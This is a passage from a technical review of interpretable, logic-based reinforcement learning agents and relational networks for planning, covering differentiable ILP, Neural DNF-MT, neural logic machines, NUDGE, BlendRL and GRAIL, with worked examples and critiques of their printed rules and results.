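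*Incorporating Relational Background Knowledge into Reinforcement Learning via Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming* (Payani and Fekri, 2020) trains agents whose only input is images. In its BoxWorld task, up to five boxes start on the floor, and the agent must stack them on the blue one. An image network estimates each box's horizontal and vertical position. Hand-written rules derive On, Above and IsCovered from these positions, and the agent learns a rule for Move(x, y). Reward trains the image network and the rule together.

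With four boxes, this agent and a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent both needed about 7,000 episodes. With five, the logical agent needed about 20,000, while the standard agent needed more than 130,000 and still sometimes failed. The standard agent had no hand-written rules.

In a version with the penalty for readable rules, the agent learned this policy:

- Move(x, y) ← Moveable(x, y) ∧ ¬Lower(x, y)
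- Move(x, y) ← Moveable(x, y) ∧ IsBlue(y)

Moveable(x, y) is a hand-written rule for whether x can go onto y, and Lower(x, y) means x is lower than y. Taken literally, the policy can't finish a tower of three or more boxes. The last box is on the floor, lower than the top of the tower, so the first clause rules out the final move. The second clause doesn't allow it either, because the blue box is at the bottom.

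The policy works without the negation. The agent puts a box on the blue one and then moves each remaining box to the top of the tower. The "¬" is therefore probably a printing error. In either version, the agent learned only a comparison of heights and a test for blue, and a person supplied the rest.

Hand-written knowledge also mattered in GridWorld, where the agent collects keys to open locked boxes on a 12-by-12 grid. The logical agent learned the task in 700 episodes, or 4,500 when the puzzle had a dead end. The standard agent hadn't learned it after 100 million. Payani and Fekri simplified the task by letting agents choose any cell as their next destination, and gave the logical agent predicates such as IsItem. Requiring IsItem in the action rule made learning four times as fast.

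Payani and Fekri also tried the Atari game Asterix, in which the player collects objects and avoids predators. They labelled 50 scenes to help train the image network and wrote four predicates for bad moves, such as moving up when a predator is close by in the row above. The agent scored about 30,000 to 40,000 points per game. They don't print the rules it learned for Asterix or GridWorld.

### Rules about continuous measurements

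Bueff and Belle applied dNL-ILP to two simulated control tasks with continuous measurements. They turn each measurement x into conditions such as "the angle is greater than l", whose valuation is σ(c(x − l)). Training adjusts the threshold l, but a person chooses the number of thresholds and their initial range.

In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. It averaged 290.3 out of a maximum of 300 over its last 100 episodes, but training took 10,808 seconds, about five times as long as the 2,168 seconds for an ordinary network. The agent worked with only one of the four learning algorithms tested.

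This is one of the learned rules, with membership weights below 0.95 in brackets:

Left ← [0.81] Position < 2.82 ∧ Angle > −0.06 ∧ AngularVelocity > 0.08

An episode ends if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, so the first condition is always true. A true condition contributes a factor of 1 whatever its weight, so training doesn't push the weight of 0.81 towards 0 or 1, and a reader can delete the condition.

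The rest of the rule has the agent push left when the pole is falling in the positive direction. In this simulator, a positive angle means the pole leans right, so the cart has to move right to catch it. The printed rules for Right have the same problem in reverse. An agent that followed these rules would soon drop the pole, so the two action names are probably swapped.

Bueff and Belle also supplied the sine of the pole's angle, because the simulator uses it to compute the pole's motion. The average score rose only to 294.7. An episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees. Within that range, the sine differs from the angle in radians by less than 0.002, so it added almost no information.

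Lunar Lander was harder. A score of 200 indicates a successful landing, and the printed policy averaged 162.1 with a standard deviation of 110.9. Its conditions on horizontal position have weights between 0.60 and 0.82, which Bueff and Belle take as a sign of uncertainty. But these conditions are practically always true, because their thresholds are all below −1.5 or above 1.5 and an episode ends when the lander reaches −1 or 1. This suggests a simpler explanation for the weights. The agent therefore makes almost no use of its horizontal position, even though it has to land on a pad in the middle.

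### Editing a policy in Neural DNF-MT

Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, turn a trained policy into a program that a person can edit and then run as a network again. They use a neuron from Cingillioglu and Russo (2021), in *pix2rule*, in which −1 means false and 1 means true. It computes

tanh(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β), where β = δ(max |wᵢ| − Σ |wᵢ|).

The tanh function keeps the output between −1 and 1. A positive weight includes a condition, a negative weight includes its negation, and a weight of 0 leaves it out. Setting δ to 1 gives an "and", and setting it to −1 gives an "or". For example, an "and" neuron with weights of 6 for A and −6 for B has β = 6 − 12 = −6. If A is true and B is false, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, which counts as true. In every other case, the sum is −6 or less, which counts as false. The absolute value of δ rises from 0.1 to 1 during training because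 the network might learn no rules if it started at 1.

A policy has a layer of "and" neurons followed by one "or" neuron for each action, and a softmax gives the action probabilities. Baugh and colleagues extract a program in four steps.

1. Remove connections that don't affect the agent's behaviour.
2. Choose a threshold, set weights below it to 0 and change the others to 6 or −6.
3. Remove unnecessary connections again.
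4. Write each remaining neuron as a rule.

A policy that needs to act randomly keeps the "or" layer unchanged and attaches probabilities to its rules. For policies without randomness, the program and the network with weights of 6, −6 and 0 have been proved to always agree. The program can be converted to the network and back, which makes editing possible.

They tested editing in a corridor where the agent sees a three-by-three area, turns right, opens three doors and walks to the goal. An image network turns the view into 16 true-or-false features. Of 32 training runs, 26 learned to reach the goal, and 25 of those produced a program that did so in the minimum of eight moves. One program was:

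- TurnRight ← a5 ∧ a8
- Forward ← a2
- Toggle ← a3

Feature a3 means that a closed door is directly ahead, and "toggle" opens it. Feature a2 means that a wall is in the top right corner of the view, which is a good enough reason to go forward in a corridor that never changes, but not in general.

Baugh and colleagues then changed how the task ends. In one version, the agent has to toggle the goal from the cell in front of it. For this, they added the condition ¬a1 to the Forward rule and introduced a new rule, Toggle ← a1 ∧ ¬a3 ∧ a12. In the other version, the agent has to stand on the goal and toggle it. For this, they added the condition a11 to the TurnRight rule and introduced the rule Toggle ← ¬a2 ∧ ¬a3 ∧ ¬a11.

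Both edited policies finished in the fewest possible moves without more training. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed in both versions, as expected, since it had no information about the change. The edits use a1, a11 and a12, which don't appear in the original program, so the editor had to understand these features as well as the agent's rules.

### What extraction changes

The table shows the average return before and after extraction. In Blackjack and Taxi, the agents choose actions at random according to their probabilities.

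| Task | Ordinary network | Neural DNF-MT | After extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with doors | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.550 | 7.424 | 7.604 |

In Blackjack, extraction made the agent lose more and disagree with a reference policy in 28% of situations, up from 21%. In Taxi, Baugh and colleagues couldn't get the logical network to learn from reward, so they trained it to copy an ordinary network. The average return after extraction was good, but when the agent always took its most probable action, it failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 starting states.

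These two programs are also very hard to read. The Blackjack program has 37 rules that define conjunctions and 201 rules that give action probabilities, and each of those 201 rules checks all 37 conjunctions. The game has only 280 combinations of the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player has a usable ace, so a plain table would be easier to follow. Some of the Taxi rules list more than a hundred state numbers.

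Setting all the remaining weights to the same size causes much of the loss in performance. *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models* (Baugh, Perreault and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an "and" neuron with weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6. If all five conditions hold, the sum is 6. A failed condition subtracts twice the size of its weight, so the neuron still outputs true if one condition with a weight of 2 or −2 fails, but not if two of them fail or if one with a weight of −6 does. Changing every weight to 6 or −6 produces a rule that requires all five conditions.

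One solution is to replace the neuron with three rules, each containing the two large conditions and two of the small ones. On classification tasks, this kept the programs' performance closer to that of the original networks, but the tests didn't include agents.

### Propositions instead of relations

The policies of Neural DNF-MT use only propositions, such as "the agent is in cell 5" or "the hand totals 18", and have no variables that stand for objects. In *Visual Perceptual to Conceptual First-Order Rule Learning Networks*, Gao, Soldà and colleagues (2026) also describe this line of work as learning propositional rules, and say the challenge is to learn rules with variables. Bueff and Belle call their rules first-order, but those rules also describe only the measurements of a single system.

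Another of Baugh, Dickens and Russo's corridors shows how a policy without relations can fail to generalize. The agent starts in cell 7 and has to reach cell 3, but the left and right actions are reversed in cells 5 to 8. It learned to choose right in cells 5, 6 and 7 and left everywhere else, which gives the shortest route from its starting cell. If it started in cell 8, it would choose left and move to cell 9, where choosing left again would return it to cell 8. It would repeat this loop until time ran out. With a relational rule, the agent could choose right in any reversed cell to the right of the goal, which would cover cell 8 and also apply to other corridors.

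## Neural logic machines in planning and in learning many tasks

A person can read and edit a Neural DNF-MT policy, but the policy has no relations. Several later groups instead kept Dong and colleagues' neural logic machine (NLM), which handles relations, because an NLM trained on small problems also runs on large ones. Some used it to guide planning programs, and others used it to study how large a network a planning problem needs or to carry knowledge from one task to the next. Nobody can print the rules an NLM learns, and none of these groups read them.

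### Correcting a planner's estimate

A classical planner is given the preconditions and effects of every action, and it searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A heuristic, an estimate of how many actions remain, guides the search. Greedy best-first search always continues from the state with the lowest estimate. If the estimate is wrong, the planner can go back and try another state, whereas an agent that acts on its network's first choice may never recover.

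Two standard heuristics use a simplified problem in which actions never make anything false. The additive heuristic estimates the number of actions needed to reach each condition separately and adds the estimates, while the FF heuristic finds a plan for the simplified problem and counts its actions. Suppose d is on c, c is on b, b is on a, and a robot hand that holds one block at a time has to clear a. It needs five actions: lift d, put it down, lift c, put it down and lift b. Both heuristics give 3, because in the simplified problem the hand stays empty after lifting a block.

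Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, trained an NLM to supply the difference. The NLM takes the current state and the goal and outputs a single number, which the planner combines with the heuristic. In the example, the correct output is 2.

The network learns from reward. The agent loses 1 for every action until it reaches the goal, which says nothing about whether an action was a good one. Reward shaping adds a term for progress:

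r̂ = r + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here r is the original reward, s and s′ are the states before and after the action, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The potential φ roughly estimates each state's value, and Gehring and colleagues base it on the heuristic h. With r = −1, φ = −h and no discounting, an action that lowers h from 3 to 2 earns −1 − 2 + 3 = 0, while one that raises h from 3 to 4 earns −1 − 4 + 3 = −2.

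Shaping doesn't change which policy is best. A state's true value equals φ(s) plus its value under the shaped reward, so the network has to learn only the second part. With a perfect heuristic, this part would be zero except for a small mismatch caused by discounting. Gehring and colleagues remove this mismatch by replacing h with (1 − γʰ)/(1 − γ). At their discount factor of 0.999999, an estimate of 40 steps becomes 39.9992. More usefully, the replacement keeps the potential finite in dead ends, where h can be infinite.

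### Results in eight domains

The tests used eight domains from planning competitions. In Ferry, for example, a boat carries cars between locations, and in Logistics, trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Test problems were much larger than training problems. Those with blocks, for instance, had two to six blocks in training and 10 to 50 in the tests. Each search could evaluate at most 100,000 states. The table shows how many test problems the planner solved. Results for the networks are averages over 20 training runs.

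| Domain (test problems) | Heuristic | Heuristic alone | With learned correction | Network trained without a heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world (250) | Additive | 126 | 187 | 73 |
| Blocks world (250) | FF | 87 | 104 | 73 |
| Ferry (250) | Additive | 138 | 234 | 40 |
| Parking (700) | Additive | 607 | 619 | 1 |
| Logistics (250) | Additive | 106 | 54 | 0 |
| Logistics (250) | FF | 243 | 80 | 0 |
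| Satellite (250) | FF | 222 | 163 | 27 |

The correction helped a lot in the blocks world and Ferry. The gain in Parking is smaller than its standard error of 32. In Gripper, Miconic and Visitall, both heuristics already solved every problem, so any improvement could appear only as reduced search effort.

In Logistics, the correction made the planner much worse on average. The best run with the FF heuristic still evaluated fewer states than the plain heuristic on 167 problems and more on 77, so the outcome depended heavily on the random seed. Gehring and colleagues report Logistics as the exception to their gains, but performance also got worse in Satellite with the FF heuristic, where even the best run solved only 205 problems.

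To save memory, the NLMs for Satellite and Logistics had four layers, while those for the other domains had six. The network must output a single number for the planner, so the largest arity has to fall to 0 by the last layer, one step at a time. In a seven-layer network, the largest arity at each layer is 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the four-layer network followed the same pattern, its largest arities were 2, 2, 1 and 0, and it never compared three objects at once. Satellite and Logistics also had the largest test problems, with up to 246 and 96 objects respectively, so network size may not be the whole explanation.

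The heuristic seems to matter more than using an NLM. When both were trained without a heuristic, the NLM solved 73 problems in blocks world and 40 in Ferry, while a graph neural network by Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas solved 208 and 240. The NLM did better in Miconic, Satellite and Visitall. The two systems used different training algorithms, so this is only a rough comparison.

In *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023) trained NLMs on optimal plan lengths instead of rewards. On larger problems in the Ferry domain, a network that predicted the length from scratch had a mean squared error of 119. The same network had an error of 3.0 when it predicted a correction to the FF heuristic, compared with 9.8 for FF alone.

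They also took a lower bound on the plan length from a heuristic that never overestimates it. The network outputs the centre and spread of a bell curve for the true plan length. The program cuts off the part of the curve below the bound and uses the average of the rest. With both techniques, the share of blocks-world problems that the planner solved within 10,000 evaluations rose from 13% to 88%. The correction alone reached 84%, and results varied by 14 to 19 percentage points between seeds, so the bound's contribution is uncertain.

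Gehring and colleagues preferred NLMs partly because their operations have clear logical meanings. But they evaluated the networks only by how well the planner searched, as did Núñez-Molina and colleagues. A readable version of such a network would explain only its estimate of the distance to the goal. To understand why the planner chose an action, a reader would also need the record of its search.

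### From a planning problem to a network size

Researchers chose the number of layers and the breadth mostly by trial and error until Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, related both to the structure of the problem. They analyse goal regression, which works backwards from a goal by finding an action that achieves it, then treating that action's requirements as new goals to achieve in a fixed order.

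While working on one requirement, the agent may have to protect others it has already met. Suppose c is on b, b is on a, and the goal is to clear a. The agent lifts c, which makes b clear, and then needs an empty hand to lift b. It could put c on the table or back on b. Each takes one action, but only putting c on the table keeps b clear. The agent has to remember one fact while it empties its hand, so the blocks world has a regression width of 1.

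If the width is k and no predicate has more than β arguments, a network of breadth (k + 1) × β is enough, which is 4 for the blocks world. The number of layers grows with the length of the plan. Both can be smaller if a simple test of the current state shows which regression rule to use. The breadth then only needs to be large enough for that test and the input predicates, and the number of layers depends on how deeply goals are nested.

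Gripper is an easy domain, in which a robot carries balls between rooms and can go directly from any room to any other. To put a ball in a particular room, it needs these rules:

- To get the ball into the room, hold the ball, go to the room and drop it.
- To hold the ball, go to the room where it is, free a gripper and pick it up.
- To be in a room, move there.
- To free a gripper, drop whatever it holds.

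The goals are nested at most three deep, whether there are five balls or 500. Moving doesn't make the robot drop the ball, and freeing a gripper doesn't move the robot, so no fact needs protection and the width is 0. A network of breadth 2 with a fixed number of layers is enough.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes through a warehouse but can't pull them, is much harder. Suppose boxes b and c block the route of box a. Pushing b aside first may leave it on a square that c has to cross, while pushing c first may trap b. The right order depends on the whole layout, and Mao and colleagues found no simple rule for it. Their analysis gives no fixed breadth or depth for Sokoban. Adding breadth for every extra box soon becomes impractical because an NLM's computation rises steeply with breadth.

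The constructions show what network size is enough, but they generally don't prove that a smaller network must fail. For Sokoban, Mao and colleagues say only that a fixed-size network probably can't solve the problem in general.

### Adding layers as problems grow

The blocks world lies between these two cases because its breadth is fixed but its depth grows. To clear a block, the agent has to find the top of the tower above it, which takes one step of regression per block. An input predicate Above(x, y) makes these steps unnecessary, because the block to lift is then the clear block above the target. Dong and colleagues supplied comparisons that serve the same purpose, which may help explain why seven layers were enough for 50 blocks.

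Without such a predicate, the network can apply the same layer more times on larger problems. Mao and colleagues tested this with NLMs of breadth 2, trained on at most 10 objects. In Assembly, the agent picks an object of type A that matches some B, which matches some C. In their version of Logistics, a truck must find a route through mostly one-way roads. The last task is to clear a particular block.

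| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly, solved | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly, solved | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, solved | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, solved | 3, 7 and 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear a block, average moves | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Clear a block, average moves | 4, 6 and 8 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

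Assembly needs two steps of regression, and a two-layer network solved it at every size. In Logistics, a wrong turn on a one-way road can make the destination unreachable, so the three-layer network often failed on larger maps. Both blocks-world networks always succeeded, because putting random clear blocks on the table eventually clears any block. However, the network with fixed depth made many unnecessary moves.

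These results come from three seeds per network and match the theory well. However, a person used the known route lengths to choose the formulas for the number of layers. Mao and colleagues also wrote the regression rules by hand and didn't check whether the trained networks used them. A network with enough layers could have found another method.

The theory may also explain part of the trouble Gehring and colleagues had with Logistics, because a four-layer network can't follow long routes. However, their networks only had to improve an existing estimate, which is a different task.

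### Enough capacity is not enough

Adding layers to an NLM can't always make up for too little breadth. In both a ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles, every point has exactly two neighbours. Luo and colleagues show that an NLM of breadth 2 can't tell these two graphs apart, however deep it is. In their experiments, breadth-2 networks that used the maximum for reduction detected triangles with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Breadth-3 networks scored 100%, including on graphs three times as large as those in training.

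Training can fail even when the network is large enough for the task. Breadth 4 is sufficient to detect four points that are all joined to each other. But the trained networks reached only 82% on graphs of 10 points and 93% on graphs of 30, and Luo and colleagues don't know why.

Planning may not need all the combinations that breadth 3 provides. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) describes a graph network that combines relations only for pairs of objects that already appear together in a true fact. It generalised better and ran faster than networks that used every combination. How much breadth most planning domains require is still an open question.

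### Reusing predicates across tasks

Dong and colleagues trained a new network for every task, even when two tasks needed the same intermediate concepts. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead divides an NLM into a shared part, called the knowledge base, and a small module for each task. The knowledge base computes predicates at depths of one to four layers. Each task module is one more layer that can use the predicates from every depth. For each new task, the knowledge base continues training from its existing weights, while the new module starts from random weights.

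One sequence of tasks concerns graphs with some red points:

1. Is x next to a red point?
2. Are x and y exactly two edges apart?
3. Is x exactly two edges from a red point?
4. Is x exactly two edges from several red points?

For the second task, the network might compute "some point is joined to both x and y" and combine it with "x and y are not joined". The third task can reuse the first of these predicates if the shared part of the network computes it. The second task's answer is computed in its own module, so the third task doesn't receive it directly.

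He and colleagues compared this method with training the same architecture separately on each task, using four seeds. They used four tasks on arithmetic, four on trees and the four on graphs. From the second task on, the error fell faster with the shared part. The difference was small in arithmetic, where the tasks were easy, and clear in the other two domains.

He and colleagues also trained agents to build towers from up to six blocks. An agent received a reward of 100 for completing the arrangement and lost 0.1 per step. With six blocks, it had up to 84 actions to choose from, and agents that explored on their own found too few rewards to learn anything useful. The researchers therefore recorded 50,000 moves per task in advance, mixing a planner's optimal actions with random ones, and trained the agents on these records.

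The shared part gave no advantage on the first three of five tasks. On the last two, agents with the shared part learned much faster than agents trained separately, which sometimes never reached the best policy. The tasks ran from easiest to hardest, so the benefit could come from the larger number of earlier tasks or from the difficulty of the later ones. By the fifth task, the shared part had also trained on 200,000 additional moves. An ordinary neural network might benefit from the extra training too, but the experiments didn't include one.

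He and colleagues describe the result as a transfer of logic rules, but their evidence for reuse is faster learning, and they didn't identify which predicates the later tasks used. Zimmer and colleagues' incremental stacking, by contrast, passes on readable predicates that later training can't alter.

In the shared NLM, later training alters the predicates, and this causes forgetting. A module trained on the first task depends on what its inputs mean, so its answers get worse when that meaning changes. In the supervised tasks, the error on earlier tasks rose as training continued. Replaying the data from all earlier tasks kept the error low and hardly slowed learning of the new task, but it requires storing that data and training on more of it with each new task.

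Later tasks could also help with earlier ones. In the tree domain, the error on finding the root had stopped falling, but it dropped to zero once the network began learning whether two nodes are an odd number of edges apart. However, the network also kept practising the root task through replay, which might be enough to cause the drop.

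## Forward-chaining agents in Atari games

Most of the agents described so far are given facts as input, such as that block a is on block b. An Atari game provides only video frames, and many useful relations between objects, such as "close to", are a matter of degree. *Interpretable and Explainable Logical Policies via Neurally Guided Symbolic Abstraction* (Delfosse, Shindo et al., 2023) introduced NUDGE, an agent that scores the relations between the objects in a game and then chooses its action by forward chaining with weighted rules.

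NUDGE's rules are easy to read. One of them has the agent jump if an enemy is close by. A reader assumes that "close by" has its normal meaning, but the agent uses whatever the function with that name computes. If the function contains a mistake, or if training has changed it, the rule is still readable but no longer predicts when the agent will jump. The agents that followed NUDGE have the same problem, and the work on one of them, GRAIL, included an attempt to measure it.

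### From the screen to an action

NUDGE chooses an action in four steps.

1. *Find the objects.* A detector lists the objects in the scene with their types and positions. For Atari games, Delfosse and colleagues used OCAtari, a library that extracts this list from the running game, so the agent didn't have to recognise anything in the picture.
2. *Score the relations.* A valuation function computes the valuation of each ground atom. For closeby(agent, enemy), it converts the distance between the two objects into a degree of truth.
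3. *Apply the rules.* This step comes from ∂ILP. The agent multiplies the valuations of a rule's conditions. If several objects fit the rule, it combines their results with a smooth version of the maximum, γ · log Σ exp(x/γ), which is close to the largest x when γ is small. It then multiplies the result by the rule's weight.
4. *Choose an action.* Several action atoms can stand for the same button, such as "right to the key" and "right to the door". The smooth maximum combines them, and a softmax turns the valuations of the actions into probabilities.

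In one of Delfosse and colleagues' examples, the detector gives a valuation of 0.8 to "object 1 is the agent" and 0.6 to "object 2 is an enemy", and "the two objects are close" has a valuation of 0.3. The conditions for jumping then have a valuation of 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.144, so uncertainty about the objects' identities also makes the agent less likely to jump.

### One decision in GetOut

In GetOut, a game that Delfosse and colleagues adapted for their experiments, the agent has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding an enemy. The table shows three of the agent's learned rules applied to a scene in which the agent has no key and the key is on its right. The weights are learned, but the valuations are invented for this example.

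| Rule | Weight | Conditions, enemy far away | Result | Conditions, enemy near | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump if an enemy is close by | 0.574 | 0.30 | 0.172 | 0.90 | 0.517 |
| Go right if you have no key and the key is on the right | 0.291 | 0.95 | 0.276 | 0.95 | 0.276 |
| Go left if you have no key and the key is on the left | 0.315 | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

With the enemy far away, the softmax gives going right a probability of 0.37, jumping 0.34 and going left 0.29. With the enemy near, jumping is the most likely action, at 0.42. Jumping overtakes going right when "close by" reaches 0.48, because 0.574 × 0.48 is about 0.276. The printed rule doesn't include the distance at which the valuation function reaches 0.48, so it doesn't fully determine when the agent jumps.

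The probabilities are close together because the softmax, as printed, has no temperature. Even an action with a valuation of 1 is only 2.7 times as likely as one with a valuation of 0. An agent that draws its actions from these probabilities will often take actions that its rules don't support.

NUDGE can also explain a single decision by computing how much each atom's valuation affects the chosen action. In one GetOut scene where the agent goes right, the most influential atoms include "the agent has no key" and "the key is on the right". This method shows which atoms mattered, but it doesn't test whether their names describe them accurately.

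### A neural agent guides the search for rules

NLRL generates every rule that fits its templates, which soon becomes impractical in a game with many objects and relations. Delfosse and colleagues instead train an ordinary neural agent, then search for rules that agree with it. The search starts from very general rules, such as "jump if there is an enemy", and adds one condition at a time. After each round, it keeps only the k best rules and extends those. A person specifies which predicates the search may add and how often.

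The score of a rule R is

(1/N) Σ π_neural(s) · π_R(s),

where the sum runs over recorded game states s. The policy π_R uses R as its only rule, and the dot product is large when both policies favour the same action. N measures how often the conditions of R hold.

Suppose the neural agent jumps in 10 of 100 recorded states, exactly those with an enemy close by. "Jump if there is an enemy" applies in all 100 states but matches the neural agent in only 10. "Jump if an enemy is close by" applies in 10 states and matches in all of them. If N counts only the states where a rule applies, the two rules score roughly 0.1 and 1. Dividing by N prevents vague rules from scoring highest just because they apply often, but it also lets a rule score well on very few examples.

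Reinforcement learning, with the help of a critic, then trains the weights of the remaining rules. The search invents no predicates, so a reader doesn't have to work out what names like "pred4" mean. However, if the neural agent never uses a good tactic, the search may discard the rule for it.

### How well NUDGE plays

Delfosse and colleagues tested the search on GetOut and two other games. In 3Fishes, the agent eats smaller fish and avoids bigger ones, and in Loot it collects keys and opens chests. NUDGE scored higher than a neural agent trained with PPO on 3Fishes, varied less between runs on GetOut and learned faster on Loot. A version without neural guidance did worse than both agents on all three games, even though it had 30 rules for 3Fishes and 40 for Loot, while the smallest version of NUDGE had six and eight. When the researchers set all the weights to 1, the average return on Loot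 fell from 5.66 to 0.51, about the same as random play.

They also tested trained agents on changed versions of the games.

| Changed game | Random | Neural PPO | NUDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Fishes, colour decides which fish to eat | −0.64 | −0.37 | 3.26 |
| GetOut, larger world with five enemies | −22.5 | −20.88 | 3.60 |
| Loot, new chest colours | 0.56 | 0.83 | 5.63 |

For 3Fishes, a person replaced "is bigger" with "has the same colour" in NUDGE's rules. The neural agent could not learn of this change, so the result shows that NUDGE is easy to edit, not that it generalises better. Nobody edited the rules in the other two games.

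On Atari, NUDGE averaged 6,259 points in Asterix, more than the neural method DQN, and 21.4 in Freeway, about the same as DQN. An expert supplied the candidate rules for both games, so these results don't test NUDGE's rule search.

### Printed rules that don't fit their names

Two of the printed 3Fishes rules conflict when a fish is on the agent's left:

- 0.779: go right to eat a fish if you are bigger than it and it is on your left
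- 0.581: go left to eat a fish if it is close by and you are on its right

If a smaller fish is close by on the left, both rules apply, and the first has the larger weight and sends the agent away from its food. The tested agent did well on this game, so the first rule may be misprinted.

The names of the actions can also mislead. Another 3Fishes rule, named "up to eat", applies when the other fish is bigger than the agent, which is when the agent should avoid it. Delfosse and colleagues added the names to make the rules easier to follow. A rule's conditions are better evidence of what the agent does, if their predicates are accurate.

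### BlendRL combines rules with a neural policy

Rules are good at deciding where to go but clumsy at aiming and dodging. Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, therefore run a logic policy and a neural policy side by side:

π = β · π_neural + (1 − β) · π_logic

The logic policy takes a list of objects as input, and the neural policy takes the screen image. A third component computes β, the weight given to the neural policy. Suppose β is 0.7, the neural policy assigns firing a probability of 0.9, and the logic policy assigns it 0.1. The agent then fires with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, even if the logic policy gives moving right the highest probability.

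The component that sets β has rules of its own. In Kangaroo, where the player climbs ladders to reach a captive joey, three of them are:

- 0.78: use the neural policy if a monkey is close by
- 0.51: use the neural policy if a coconut is close by
- 0.11: use the logic policy if nothing is around

Training includes a small bonus for values of β near 0.5, which keeps the agent from relying on only one policy. Both policies may therefore contribute to an action, in which case the rules explain only part of it.

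The language model GPT-4o wrote the predicates, the rules and the code for the valuation functions. The researchers' prompts already contained the strategy, for instance that the player should go right if the ladder is on the right and on the same level, so GPT-4o mostly translated such sentences into rules. With five example rules from NUDGE, it produced correct rules in all ten attempts for each game, and without examples it never did.

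The table shows average scores. In Seaquest, a submarine shoots sharks, rescues divers and must surface for air. In Donkey Kong, the player climbs to the top while avoiding barrels.

| Game | BlendRL | NUDGE | PPO | DQN | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 12,619 | 3,058 | 790 | 2,696 | 2,739 |
| Seaquest | 4,204 | 64 | 837 | 2,794 | 4,425 |
| Donkey Kong | 3,541 | 122 | 2,080 | 253 | 7,320 |

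NUDGE's scores are low partly because it had to use BlendRL's rules. Shindo and colleagues left punching, shooting and jumping over barrels out of the prompts for the rules, to see whether the neural policy would learn these skills. BlendRL could learn them, but NUDGE couldn't. The comparison therefore measures how much the neural policy adds to an incomplete set of rules. It doesn't show how NUDGE would do with rules for fighting.

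When the researchers removed the enemies and barrels, BlendRL still earned average returns of 187, 113 and 263 on the three games, while PPO earned nothing. PPO had learned to collect points from enemies and had no other source of reward.

BlendRL also needs less memory than ∂ILP because it stores the rules as a graph that links each rule only to the atoms it uses, instead of a table of every rule against every atom. With the graph, one graphics card could run more than 500 copies of Seaquest at once during training, compared with about 100 with the table.

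### A "close by" that grows with distance

The BlendRL paper prints some of the code that GPT-4o wrote. The function for "close by" in Kangaroo and Donkey Kong computes the distance d between two objects and returns σ(d), multiplied by a number that indicates whether the object is present. The sigmoid σ increases with d, so the valuation is lowest when the objects touch. The table compares this function with σ((20 − d)/4), which increases as the objects get closer.

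| Distance | Printed function | Function that measures closeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.991 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.977 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

With the printed function, the rule "use the neural policy if a monkey is close by" would mean roughly "use the neural policy if a monkey is anywhere on the screen". The function's name begins with an underscore, which programmers often use for helper functions, so other code may correct the result before the agent uses it.

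Later evidence suggests that the problem could be real. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) plotted the value of BlendRL's "close by enemy" predicate for Seaquest and found it nearly the same all over the screen. This suggests that an enemy's distance made little difference to whether the neural policy took over, although a reader of BlendRL's rules would expect it to take over when a shark approaches.

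The printed "left of" has a milder fault. It applies the sigmoid to the result of a comparison, which Python treats as 1 if true and 0 if false, so "left of" scores at most 0.73 when true and can still score 0.5 when false. The true case scores higher, so the rules can favour the correct action, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that the player is halfway to being left of the ladder.

Neither fault would necessarily show up in the score. The neural policy can play well in situations that the rules were supposed to handle, and training can adjust the weights to suit a badly designed predicate.

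### GRAIL learns what the relations mean

Even correct code for "left of" may not suit every game. In Kangaroo, being left of a ladder is useful only on the same platform. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth. In Skiing, the player moves downhill and has to steer before reaching a flag. GRAIL keeps BlendRL's design but replaces the coded valuation functions with small neural networks.

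Each network takes the horizontal and vertical distances between two objects, as fractions of the screen size, and outputs a valuation. It has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons. Rewards train the network through the rules. When the rule "go right if you are left of the ladder" leads to success, training raises the valuation of "left of" for the positions where the agent used the rule.

Reward alone doesn't protect the meaning of the word, however. It can teach the network where going right pays off, which isn't the same as where the player is left of a ladder. Shindo and colleagues therefore had a language model, either GPT-4o or Claude 4 Sonnet, write a generic function for each relation, and they penalised the network for departing from it. The full loss is

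L = L_RL + (1 − γ · t/T) · c · L_align.

- L_RL is BlendRL's usual loss.
- L_align compares the network with the generic function at 49 × 49 relative positions.
- c sets the strength of the penalty.
- t/T is the fraction of training completed, and γ sets how far the penalty fades. At γ = 1 it reaches zero by the end.

The comparison uses cross-entropy. If the generic function gives 0.9 at a position, the loss is 0.33 when the network also gives 0.9 and 1.47 when it gives 0.2.

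Training has two stages. In the first, the researchers remove the enemies, switch off the neural policy, fix the rule weights and reward only major goals. The relations are then the only part of the policy that can improve. In the second, they freeze the relations and train the neural policy and the blending rules on the full game. The table shows average returns from the first stage.

| Source of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
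|---|---|---|
| Expert's code | 3,683 | 983 |
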